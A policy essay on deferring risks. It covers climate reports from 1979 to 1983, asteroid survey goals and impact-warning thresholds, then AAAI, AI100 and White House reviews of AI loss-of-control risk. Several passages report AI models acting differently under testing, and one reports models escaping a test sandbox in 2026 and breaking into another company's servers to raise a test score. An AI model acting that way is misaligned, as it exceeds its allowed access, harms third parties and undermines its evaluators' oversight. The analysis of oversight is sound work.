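In July 1979 nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, because the White House science office wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of global warming. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group looked for an overlooked effect that might cancel the warming and could not find one. The climate scientist Rahmstorf (2015) called the estimate "well confirmed today", and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, also gave 3°C as its best estimate.

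The group also saw why the warming might be hard to notice in time. The ocean absorbs heat, which delays the warming of the air but doesn't reduce how warm it eventually gets. Charney and his colleagues wrote that people might get no warning "until the CO2 loading is such that an appreciable climate change is inevitable". Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that had set up the group, wrote in his foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

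A second panel checked these findings in 1982 and saw no need for substantial changes. Its conclusions, which the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reprinted, include a response time of 20 to 30 years for the atmosphere and the top 500 metres of the ocean together. A simple model shows what this does to a warning. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles overnight and the temperature then closes the gap at a steady proportional rate. After t years, the share of the final warming that has appeared is:

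1 − e^(−t/τ)

If the climate's response time, τ, is 25 years, only 33 percent of the eventual warming from a sudden rise in carbon dioxide has appeared after ten years. A government that waited until it measured 1°C of warming at that point would already be committed to 3°C. Carbon dioxide actually rises gradually, but the temperature still lags behind it.

### The decision to wait

Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for a broader study in 1980, in a law that also subsidised synthetic fuel made from coal and shale. Some scientists had objected that such fuel would release more carbon dioxide than oil. The Academy gave the study to a committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had sat on Suomi's board.

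The economist Thomas Schelling had already led a smaller panel on the social side of the problem, and most of Nierenberg's committee had served on it. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes the panel's conclusion from the spring of 1980, which sums up the case for deferral: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

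The committee's own report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983, and much of it made the danger look more distant. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to reach about twice its earlier level around 2070, whereas the usual method, extending past growth in fuel use, gave 2035. The oceanographer Roger Revelle forecast a sea-level rise of about 70 centimetres over the next century, roughly half the lowest earlier estimate, and thought the West Antarctic ice sheet would probably last for centuries. A group under Gunter Weller concluded that the temperature record did not yet prove that warming had begun.

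So the committee recommended research, monitoring and work on other sources of energy, and suggested that it might be easier to start with greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. It did not recommend burning less coal or oil in the near term. Its members were still uneasy. Nierenberg wrote in the preface that such problems should not be "avoided or ignored until the fog lifts", and the executive summary includes the sentence "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." Nordhaus and Yohe, in their chapter for the National Academy of Sciences, opposed planning for only the most likely future, because "to limit analysis to the best-guess path is to limit one's options".

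The plan was weak on how to revisit the question. The committee discussed at length what to measure, but it did not tie any measurement to a change in fuel policy. Temperature was also a poor trigger on the report's own evidence, because Chapter 4 reprints in full the 1979 summary, which says that a warning might come too late.

### The dispute over the 1983 report

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused William Nierenberg of playing down the danger. By their account, scientists in 1980 were moving toward agreement that governments should limit carbon dioxide. The physical scientists on the committee shared this concern, but the report's opening synthesis followed the economists, who expected people to adapt. The historians suspected that politics played a part, since Nierenberg was a conservative who had served on Ronald Reagan's transition team. They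 also cited a review by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who objected that the draft gave the impression of "let's cool it". They found no sign that the committee had answered him.

Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues published a reply two years later. He and Victoria Tschinkel are William Nierenberg's children, so they had a family reputation to defend, but they worked from the committee's papers and made several points that are hard to get around:

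- Suomi's board chose William Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide a year before Reagan's election, while Jimmy Carter was president.
- Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects, so it was natural to include economists.
- A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the synthesis, with some editing by the chairman. The preface records that the members endorsed it and that there were no major dissents.
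- All but two of the outside reviewers thought the balance about right. Weinberg was one of the two, and he wanted the committee to promote nuclear power. The other wanted a *less* alarming report.

They also compared the report with one the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published two days earlier. The EPA forecast much faster warming but did not recommend early cuts either. It found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference, and judged such a ban economically and politically impossible.

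The reply has the better evidence on the charge that one man overrode his colleagues, but it has gaps. The family could not find the draft that the reviewers read or the committee's answers to them, and a lack of recorded dissent is only moderate evidence that everyone agreed. The family also understates how far the argument for action had got. In January 1981 the President's Council on Environmental Quality opposed massive increases in the use of coal and oil shale. The council's chairman, Gus Speth, called the problem "too important and too close upon us to be neglected" in energy policy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US. urged*.

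For anyone deciding what to defer, the reply is the more worrying of the two accounts. If Oreskes and her co-authors are right, a more careful choice of chairman might have prevented the trouble. In the family's account, a distinguished committee agreed to wait, with hardly an objection, on the basis of forecasts that turned out fairly well. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues note that the committee's projections came much closer than the EPA's to what the IPCC believed in 2007. But the committee had no plan to return to the question, and good forecasting did not make up for that.

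In 1995 the IPCC concluded that people were having a discernible influence on the climate, which was the evidence Weller's group had been looking for. By then oil, coal and car companies had spent years lobbying against limits on emissions through the Global Climate Coalition. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

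Waiting those twelve years for proof directly added little warming. The world released roughly 260 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1984 and 1995. The IPCC's rule of thumb is that each thousand billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, so these emissions added about 0.12°C, and no policy could have avoided all of it. The greater harm was that the world went on building power stations, roads and whole industries around fossil fuels, so the cuts it needed kept getting bigger. Yearly emissions from these fuels rose from about 19 billion tonnes in 1983 to almost 38 billion in 2024.

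### Counting asteroids

Astronomers took a different approach, partly because an asteroid's path is easy to predict once someone has found it. Congress asked NASA in 1990 how to speed up the search, and in 1992 a workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey. Six new telescopes around the world would spend 25 years looking for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could ruin harvests across the planet. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

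Surveying first meant putting off building defences. A deflection mission depends on the asteroid's size and orbit, so there was little to design before anyone had found one. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro added in 1994 that a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. Waiting also carried little risk. If an asteroid of this size hits about once in 500,000 years, the chance of a hit during a 25-year search is 1 in 20,000.

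Congress did not pay for the six telescopes. Interest grew in July 1994, when pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, and in 1998 NASA set itself a goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. It fell a little short in 2008. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93 percent. (The total is always an estimate, and the 1992 workshop had put it at about 2,000.)

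Smaller asteroids can still destroy a city or a region, and there are many more of them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. It did not provide enough money, and NASA said in 2007 that it could not afford to start a new programme. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had found about 10 percent, and by the deadline it had found around 40 percent. NASA has committed to launching an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, by June 2028, and will probably not reach the 90 percent goal until the late 2030s.

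NASA missed the goal badly, and a legal deadline without a budget does not get telescopes built. But because the law specified the size of asteroid, the share to be found and the date, the shortfall was undeniable, and astronomers could cite it each time they asked for money. Someone trying to show in 1990 that the government had broken its promise on carbon dioxide would have had no such figure to cite.

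### How a probability sets off a notice

In March 1998 astronomers announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later, after a colleague found old photographs that gave a better orbit. Their embarrassment was one reason they agreed on rules for announcing possible impacts. Since the mid-2010s, two international groups have used fixed thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across has over a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. A second group, made up of space agencies, starts planning possible missions when an object more than about 50 metres across has over a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. The groups recommend that governments start preparing on the ground when an object more than about 20 metres across has at least a 10 percent chance of hitting within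 20 years.

The network and the space agencies applied these rules to asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed closest to the Earth. It was about 60 metres across, and some of its possible paths hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its notice two days later. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, then fell to about 0.3 percent on 20 February and 0.004 percent on 24 February. Meanwhile, the space agencies had met and decided to keep observing before planning a mission.

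When an asteroid is going to miss narrowly, the estimated chance of a hit usually rises before it falls, though the rise in this case alarmed many people. Astronomers estimate the chance by finding the range of orbits that fit the observations about equally well and counting the share that hit. If the possible positions on the impact date lie evenly along a line a million kilometres long that crosses the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, the chance is about 1.3 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and it still crosses the Earth, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Once the line no longer crosses the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

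The network sent out a notice about an asteroid that was going to miss, and the rules had allowed for that by requiring little effort in the first response. The rules don't help with objects nobody has seen. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across approached from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground could not spot it. It exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people.

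### The two cases against the five conditions

| Condition for a sensible deferral | Asteroids | Climate change after 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Later work is more productive | Yes, because a mission depends on the particular object | Partly, because forecasts improved and clean energy became cheaper |
| A recognisable warning comes | Yes for asteroids with known orbits, often not for small ones | Yes, but late, because the ocean hides the warming |
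| Warning time exceeds lead time | Usually, for large asteroids | No, because replacing an energy system takes decades |
| Delay closes no option | Yes, because the asteroid's path stays the same | No, because much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries |
| Someone must return to the risk | NASA, with a legal goal and too little money | Scientific boards, with no date or trigger |

Nobody earns a living from an asteroid's approach, and putting off a decision about it for five years does not make it harder to deflect, as long as enough time remains. People have also used the time to prepare. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

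Emissions come from things people want, such as heating and transport, and each year of delay adds workers, shareholders and voters who would lose from a limit. The earlier worked example kept w, the chance of a timely warning, fixed during the wait, but for climate change w falls as opposition grows and the cuts needed get larger. A deferral that passed the test in 1983 could have failed it by 1990 even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

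### What carries over to AI

AI most resembles the asteroid problem where something can be measured. A few companies train the most capable systems, and testers can examine a model before its release, so responses to particular test results can be decided in advance. Rules like those for asteroids, in which a low threshold triggers a modest response and a higher one triggers a larger response, would suit AI well.

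AI risk is harder to measure than asteroid risk. Astronomers in different countries use the same physics and get similar answers. In February 2025, the European Space Agency's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 2.8 percent, close to NASA's. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is not a probability of catastrophe, and experts who see the same score disagree widely about what it implies. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas an asteroid moves the same way whether or not a telescope is pointing at it. This possibility is the problem behind the treacherous turn.

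Politically, AI is much more like climate change than like asteroids. It makes money, people come to depend on it, and any company or country that holds back fears that its rivals will not. Delaying limits therefore builds opposition to them, as it did with fossil fuels. As with climate change, the warning can also lag behind the danger, though for a different reason. A model may have an ability for months before anyone finds the prompt or software that brings it out.

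But climate scientists in 1979 had measured carbon dioxide directly since 1958 and could say roughly how much warming a doubling would cause. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much the chance of losing control of an AI rises when a company doubles its computing power. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to eight years, which is often enough for a problem that grows over decades but too slow for AI risk, which can change within a year.

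Decisions about AI can be easier to reverse than carbon emissions. Governments cannot take back the carbon dioxide emitted in the 1980s, but a company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own computers. Researchers can also stop a line of work while they agree on rules, as biologists did before their 1975 meeting at Asilomar on recombinant DNA. This advantage lasts only while developers control their models and are willing to switch them off, so anyone who relies on it as a reason to wait needs to check regularly that both are still true.

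Neither comparison helps much in estimating how likely we are to lose control of advanced AI. Craters on the Earth and Moon show roughly how often large asteroids hit, and ancient ice and sediments show how the climate has changed before. There is no record of past losses of control over advanced AI to estimate a rate from, so a committee that defers this risk has to set its thresholds by judgment. It should expect to revise them far more often than astronomers do theirs.

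## The 2009 AAAI panel and the hundred-year study that followed

One of the first committees of AI researchers to defer the risk of losing control of AI set no thresholds. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked colleagues to consider how progress in AI might affect society. He chaired the group with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

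The panel had 25 members, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team built the robot car that won a 2005 race across the Mojave Desert. Nearly all the members designed AI systems or worked on the theory behind such systems. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nick Bostrom was a member, though both had already published warnings about superintelligence.

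Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe the panel's three subgroups. The first examined popular hopes and fears about AI's long-term future, including loss of control. The second studied nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, and how a machine should hand control back to a person. The third, on ethics and law, asked who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens to people when a machine with no feelings appears to care about them.

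After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mostly because it is a pleasant place to think, but they also had in mind a 1975 meeting held there on the hazards of combining DNA. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines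 in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared.

Unlike the biologists, who had put off their research until they could deal with the risk, the AI panel put off dealing with the risk and let research continue. Horvitz and Selman hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the 1975 report, but they thought the two situations were very different. Biologists had faced a sudden new power and rapid discoveries, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. The sense of urgency came from outside the field, from books and films about a coming "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform the world beyond prediction.

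This was a fair description of AI in 2009, and it gives a reason to wait. That reason depended on slow progress, so the wait should have ended once progress sped up. The chairs noted some early signs of this, such as more AI products in daily use and software kits that let people outside research build their own systems. But they didn't say how much faster progress would have to get before the panel's conclusions stopped holding, and they didn't assign anyone to check.

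### Doubt, reassurance and research

Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale. They had good historical reasons to distrust bold forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can.

The subgroup on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, separate the different forms it might take, and work out how likely and dangerous each would be. The panel broadly agreed that more research on predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex software would be worthwhile.

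The trouble is that the panel wanted to reassure the public about an outcome before anyone had done the research that would show how likely it was. It gave no figure either. In the earlier worked example, a 1 in 10 chance that a risk is real justifies spending on preparation and a 1 in 10,000 chance does not, and "low likelihood" could mean either. (The press drew its own conclusion. The New York Times covered the panel in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".)

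A final report would have been the natural place to settle this, but none seems to have appeared. In August 2009 the chairs called their paper an interim report and said the final one was still to come. Five years later, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described the AAAI study as the origin of a new project and Asilomar as the study's final gathering, but mentioned no later report. So the panel recorded the proposal to define an intelligence explosion, then left it with no one responsible for it and no deadline.

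### Malware before the evidence

The panel treated criminal uses of AI differently. Its members imagined malicious software that would study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no one who had tried this, but the panel still recommended new work on security, cryptography and detecting intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

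If lack of evidence was no reason to delay work on malware, it can't have been the whole reason to delay work on loss of control. The chairs don't explain the difference, but there are several possible explanations. Criminals already wrote viruses, so AI would be improving a familiar crime, whereas nobody had ever seen an intelligence explosion. Security researchers also had methods to build on. Robin Hanson's complaint that nobody can control a system before knowing how it works hardly applies to better intrusion detection, which helps against ordinary hackers even if AI-enhanced malware never arrives. The members may also have thought malware much more likely.

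These are good reasons to spend more on malware than on loss of control, but much weaker reasons to spend almost nothing on the latter. Toby Ord's list of work best done early includes finding out which direction to take, and a small group could have spent a year defining an intelligence explosion at the cost of a few salaries.

The malware was not especially close either. In November 2025, sixteen years after the interim report, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Smaller cases came earlier, but for most of those years "shorter-term" described how easily researchers could picture the problem rather than how soon it would arrive.

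### Selman's account of what changed

Selman looked back on the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk from around the middle of the 2010s. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel's members had found them alarmist. Barry Turner listed disregarding complaints from outsiders among the reasons people miss the signs of a coming disaster, although outsiders are also often wrong.

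Selman reported that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main cause was that machines were starting to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs, assuming that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Even Thrun's desert-crossing car had, in Selman's words, driven around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to those older methods.

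Perception had improved because of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had given up on neural networks. Commercial money had also arrived on a scale the field had never seen. The case for waiting in 2009 had rested on progress being steady and slightly disappointing. That stopped being true within about five years, which surprised the experts who had relied on it.

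Selman still saw large gaps, including in common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" is the table. By 2019 the best language models resolved about nine in ten sentences of this kind. If AAAI had decided to convene a new panel when models could do this, the condition would have been met three years before ChatGPT. But researchers disagreed about whether the models understood the sentences or had found a shortcut, and if AAAI had wanted to keep waiting, it could have cited that disagreement.

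More researchers now expected human-level AI, but Selman found no agreement on what to do about it. He thought the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA offered limited help. The experiments discussed there had posed an immediate danger to laboratory workers and the public, and physical containment solved much of the problem. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the same underlying technology is used in self-driving cars and trading systems. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, for example by proving mathematical limits on their behaviour or having a separate program monitor them.

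### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz concluded from the AAAI panel that no single study could deal with its questions. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. A standing committee with rotating members recruits a new panel every five years, and each panel spends about a year assessing AI and its effects on people. The committee can also call special studies between panels.

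The hundred-year study fixed the largest fault in the 2009 arrangement by giving the risk a review date and a committee responsible for making sure the review happened. Loss of control was one of 18 topics Horvitz suggested for the panels. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a study could reduce public anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or offer guidance on preventing them.

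He was open about expecting the harm from slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for instance, to keep outweighing the concerns people had raised about AI. His topics also included whether fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research. Still, he asked the right questions about loss of control, and they were more specific than anything the 2009 panel had left behind.

### The reports of 2016 and 2021

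The first AI100 panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016, and the White House report published the following month drew on it. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the panel. Five of its 17 members, including Stone, had also served on the AAAI panel.

The study panel's 2016 report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", looked at how AI might change eight areas of life in a typical North American city by 2030, beginning with transport. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and that nobody was likely to do so soon. They also worried that public fear could slow AI or drive it underground, hindering work on making it safe. Their position on loss of control was close to that of the 2009 panel.

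Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the second panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Only one of its 17 members, Craig Boutilier, had served on the AAAI panel. By then the project had adopted 12 standing questions, which each new panel answers so that readers can compare the answers over time. One of the questions is what the most pressing dangers of AI are.

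In their answer, Littman and his colleagues wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as the systems grow more capable and society depends on them more. This went further than the 2016 panel, but they gave the point only a few lines before turning to dangers they considered more important at the time. The first was "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any problem when it is only a tool. Next came the use of statistical predictions in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. They judged that AI was still far short of human-like intelligence. Neither panel worked through the questions about loss of control that Horvitz had set out in 2014.

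OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after the second report.

### The report of 2026

The third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Stanford announced it with an article headed "The World Has Changed", according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 main takeaways. The first is scaling, the practice of building AI systems with ever more computing power and data, which the panel credits with most of the progress since 2021. Cybersecurity is sixth. The tenth is that AI risks people once saw as pure science fiction "are now emerging". The list may not be a ranking, but the tenth takeaway is a clear change from 2016 regardless of its position.

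One of the panel's examples is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without their usual safeguards, when some of them, without being told to, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the models reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software and looked for secret information that would help them in the test.

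This was far smaller than the large-scale loss of control that the 2009 panel had doubted, and OpenAI could still shut its models down. But it combined a risk the panel had wanted to prepare for before any evidence existed, an AI-driven break-in, with one it had told the public not to expect, AI systems acting against their owner's wishes. It came only eight months after Anthropic's report of the spying campaign.

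The 2016 panel was reassured because no machines had lasting goals of their own. Anyone watching for such goals as a warning sign would have missed this incident, because the models needed only a temporary goal, a better test score. Turner's theory predicts this sort of mistake, in which people miss one danger while watching carefully for another they already have in mind.

According to Infobae, Wooldridge's panel admitted that the 2021 report had not predicted ChatGPT, and warned that its own report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk on the findings in which Wooldridge asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

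The 2021 panel had presented its insiders' perspective as an advantage, naming it in the introduction (reprinted in The Science of Where Magazine) as one of two features that made AI100 unique. The panel also had a place to discuss scaling, since one of the standing questions is whether engineers do better in the long run by building human ways of thinking into AI systems. Selman had described a very similar surprise about deep learning some years earlier. Two misses in the same direction are a reason to be careful about deferring a risk mainly because of experts' sense of how fast AI is progressing. That includes the new panel's view that scaling is now running into limits on data and computing power. The misses do not prove that insiders always underestimate progress, since Simon's generation overestimated it.

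### Is five years too long?

AI changes much more in five years than the climate does. Training a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021 and costs close to $500 million in 2026, according to figures Infobae cites from the third report. The cost doubled about every nine months, or between six and seven times from one report to the next.

AI abilities can change even faster. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, solved 15 percent of a set of cybersecurity problems in 2024 and 93 percent about two years later. A review held every five years could miss that entire rise.

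The cost of a long interval is easy to work out. Let T be the time between reviews and L the lead time for a response. If a sign of danger appears just after a review, and nobody acts on it until the next one, the time from the sign to a working response is:

T + L

If signs are equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the average delay is T/2 + L. With a five-year interval and a rule that takes three years to write and enforce, the longest delay is eight years and the average is five and a half. With yearly reviews, the longest is four years and the average is three and a half. Reviewing every three months would cut the longest delay by only another nine months, because most of the delay is the time it takes to write and enforce the rule. An agency that already reviews AI once a year should therefore work on responding faster before it adds more reviews.

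ChatGPT, for example, came out early in the interval, so almost four years passed before another AI100 panel reported. Wooldridge and his colleagues managed to include an incident less than four months old, so the panel's own work was not the main cause of the delay.

The next interval between reports may matter more. In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, saw a "realistic possibility" of superintelligent AI within five years, according to NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*. AI100's fourth report is due in late 2031. If the institute is right, the 2026 panel could be the last to report before superintelligence arrives. Anyone setting a review date has to allow for that possibility, even though plenty of experts think five years is much too soon.

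Horvitz designed AI100 to build up a record over generations, and it does that well, so it would be unfair to judge it only as an alarm. A panel will meet in 2031 whether or not AI is in the news, and it will have to say which dangers are most pressing and compare its answer with those of the last two panels. Organisations that publish more frequently seldom check their old forecasts. AI100 had kept the question and the answer, so Wooldridge could ask what the insiders had got wrong.

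The project also has most of what it needs to respond faster. The AI Index, a yearly collection of measurements that began in 2017, grew out of AI100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The standing committee has held workshops between reports, and in 2024 Horvitz and three other leaders of the project published an essay with ten priorities for AI research and policy. But a four-person essay doesn't replace a new panel, and the committee has no obligation to convene one when the measurements change sharply. It could commit in advance to doing more, for example by starting a special study whenever an AI system breaks out of a test environment and attacks someone else's computers, a rule that would have led to a study in the summer of 2026.

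AI100 cannot make anyone respond to its reports. Horvitz gave the standing committee the task of communicating each report to relevant organisations and discussing what it implies, and a university project can do little more. A government that relies on AI100 to monitor AI still needs an official of its own who must read each report and has the power to act on it.

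## The 2016 White House report and its list of milestones

For a short time, the US government had officials whose job included watching for general AI. In May 2016 the White House set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence under the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the government. The subcommittee's members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. That summer the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted five public workshops and collected 161 written comments. The resulting report, NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October with 23 recommendations.

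Most of the 2016 White House report deals with AI that people were already using or would use soon, such as self-driving cars and software that advises judges on sentencing. Only a few pages concern machines as capable as people.

### The case for leaving policy alone

The officials distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from general AI, their name for AGI. They saw a "broad chasm" between the two and noted that decades of attempts to broaden narrow systems had made little progress. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

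The officials then described the danger fairly, as an intelligence explosion that could put machines beyond human control and leave people "extinct at worst". They doubted this would happen but didn't rule it out. They concluded that such fears should have little impact on current policy, because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some longer-term research.

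This is a better argument than simply saying the danger is far away. If one policy is best whether or not a danger is real, people can act together without settling how likely the danger is. But the argument still depends on a forecast of when general AI will arrive. The NSTC limited it to the near and medium term, and if general AI arrived within that period, one policy would presumably no longer be best in both cases.

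### Decades, or a coin flip

The president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the government's chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in a covering letter that machines were very unlikely to match people in all areas in the next 20 years, or by late 2036. But the NSTC also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

These are hard to reconcile. Suppose general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year from 2016, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that the total reaches 50 percent by 2040. The chance that it arrives by 2036 is then:

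1 − 0.5^(20/24) ≈ 44%

If the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs steadily, the figure is still about 38 percent. For it to be below 10 percent, a generous reading of "very unlikely", more than 40 percentage points of the probability would have to lie in the four years after 2036. The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and were entitled to discount them. But they cited no survey to support the consensus they preferred, and in their own footnote they said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

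Another footnote cites a large review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. A second review, of 95 predictions about AI made since 1950, found that most put general AI "in the next 20 years". The officials treated this record of excessive optimism as a reason to distrust early dates. They added that Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. However, they also noted that recent progress in image recognition had been faster than experts had expected. On a popular test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

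If long forecasts are close to worthless, "at least decades" is no safer a basis for policy than "within 20 years". The sensible response is to rely less on predicted dates and more on watching for milestones, which is roughly what the officials recommended. President Obama reasoned the same way in an interview with Wired that autumn. He had told his national security team to concentrate on nearer threats, but saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, our children or grandchildren would see it coming and figure it out. His remarks appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to study how to control advanced AI. Obama was assuming that people would recognise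 the warning and have enough time to act on it, which are two of the conditions any sensible deferral has to meet.

### Would the policies have been the same?

The written comments are a good test of this claim because both people who feared superintelligence and people who scoffed at it told the government what they wanted.

The claim is well supported on regulation. Trade groups such as the Application Developers Alliance, whose comments OSTP published, asked for light regulation, but so did MIRI. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, advised against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain and AI might soon do a great deal of good. He asked for research instead.

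The two sides were also close on safety research. AAAI, whose 2009 panel had played down loss of control, told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. But it still called research on safer AI urgent and wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep up with them.

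This supports the premise, but the government then did less than the two sides agreed on. Recommendation 19 leaves safety engineering to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, and doesn't mention public money. None of the 23 recommendations addresses limits on speed and scale. A companion research plan did make safety and security one of its seven strategies, so the subject had some place in federal research.

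Other policies would have differed, and the clearest case is research spending. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and Recommendation 13 called for a steady increase, which officials expected to bring faster progress. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. If fears of superintelligence were unfounded, faster progress was mostly good news. If they were justified, it would shorten the time left for learning to control the machines, and the government should have made sure that safety research grew first, or at least faster. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had sent in four topics that it called "shovel ready", including how to stop a system from resisting interruption and how to supervise one when people can rarely check its work. (Federal money may not have changed the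 overall pace much, since the NSTC itself expected companies to be the main engine of progress.)

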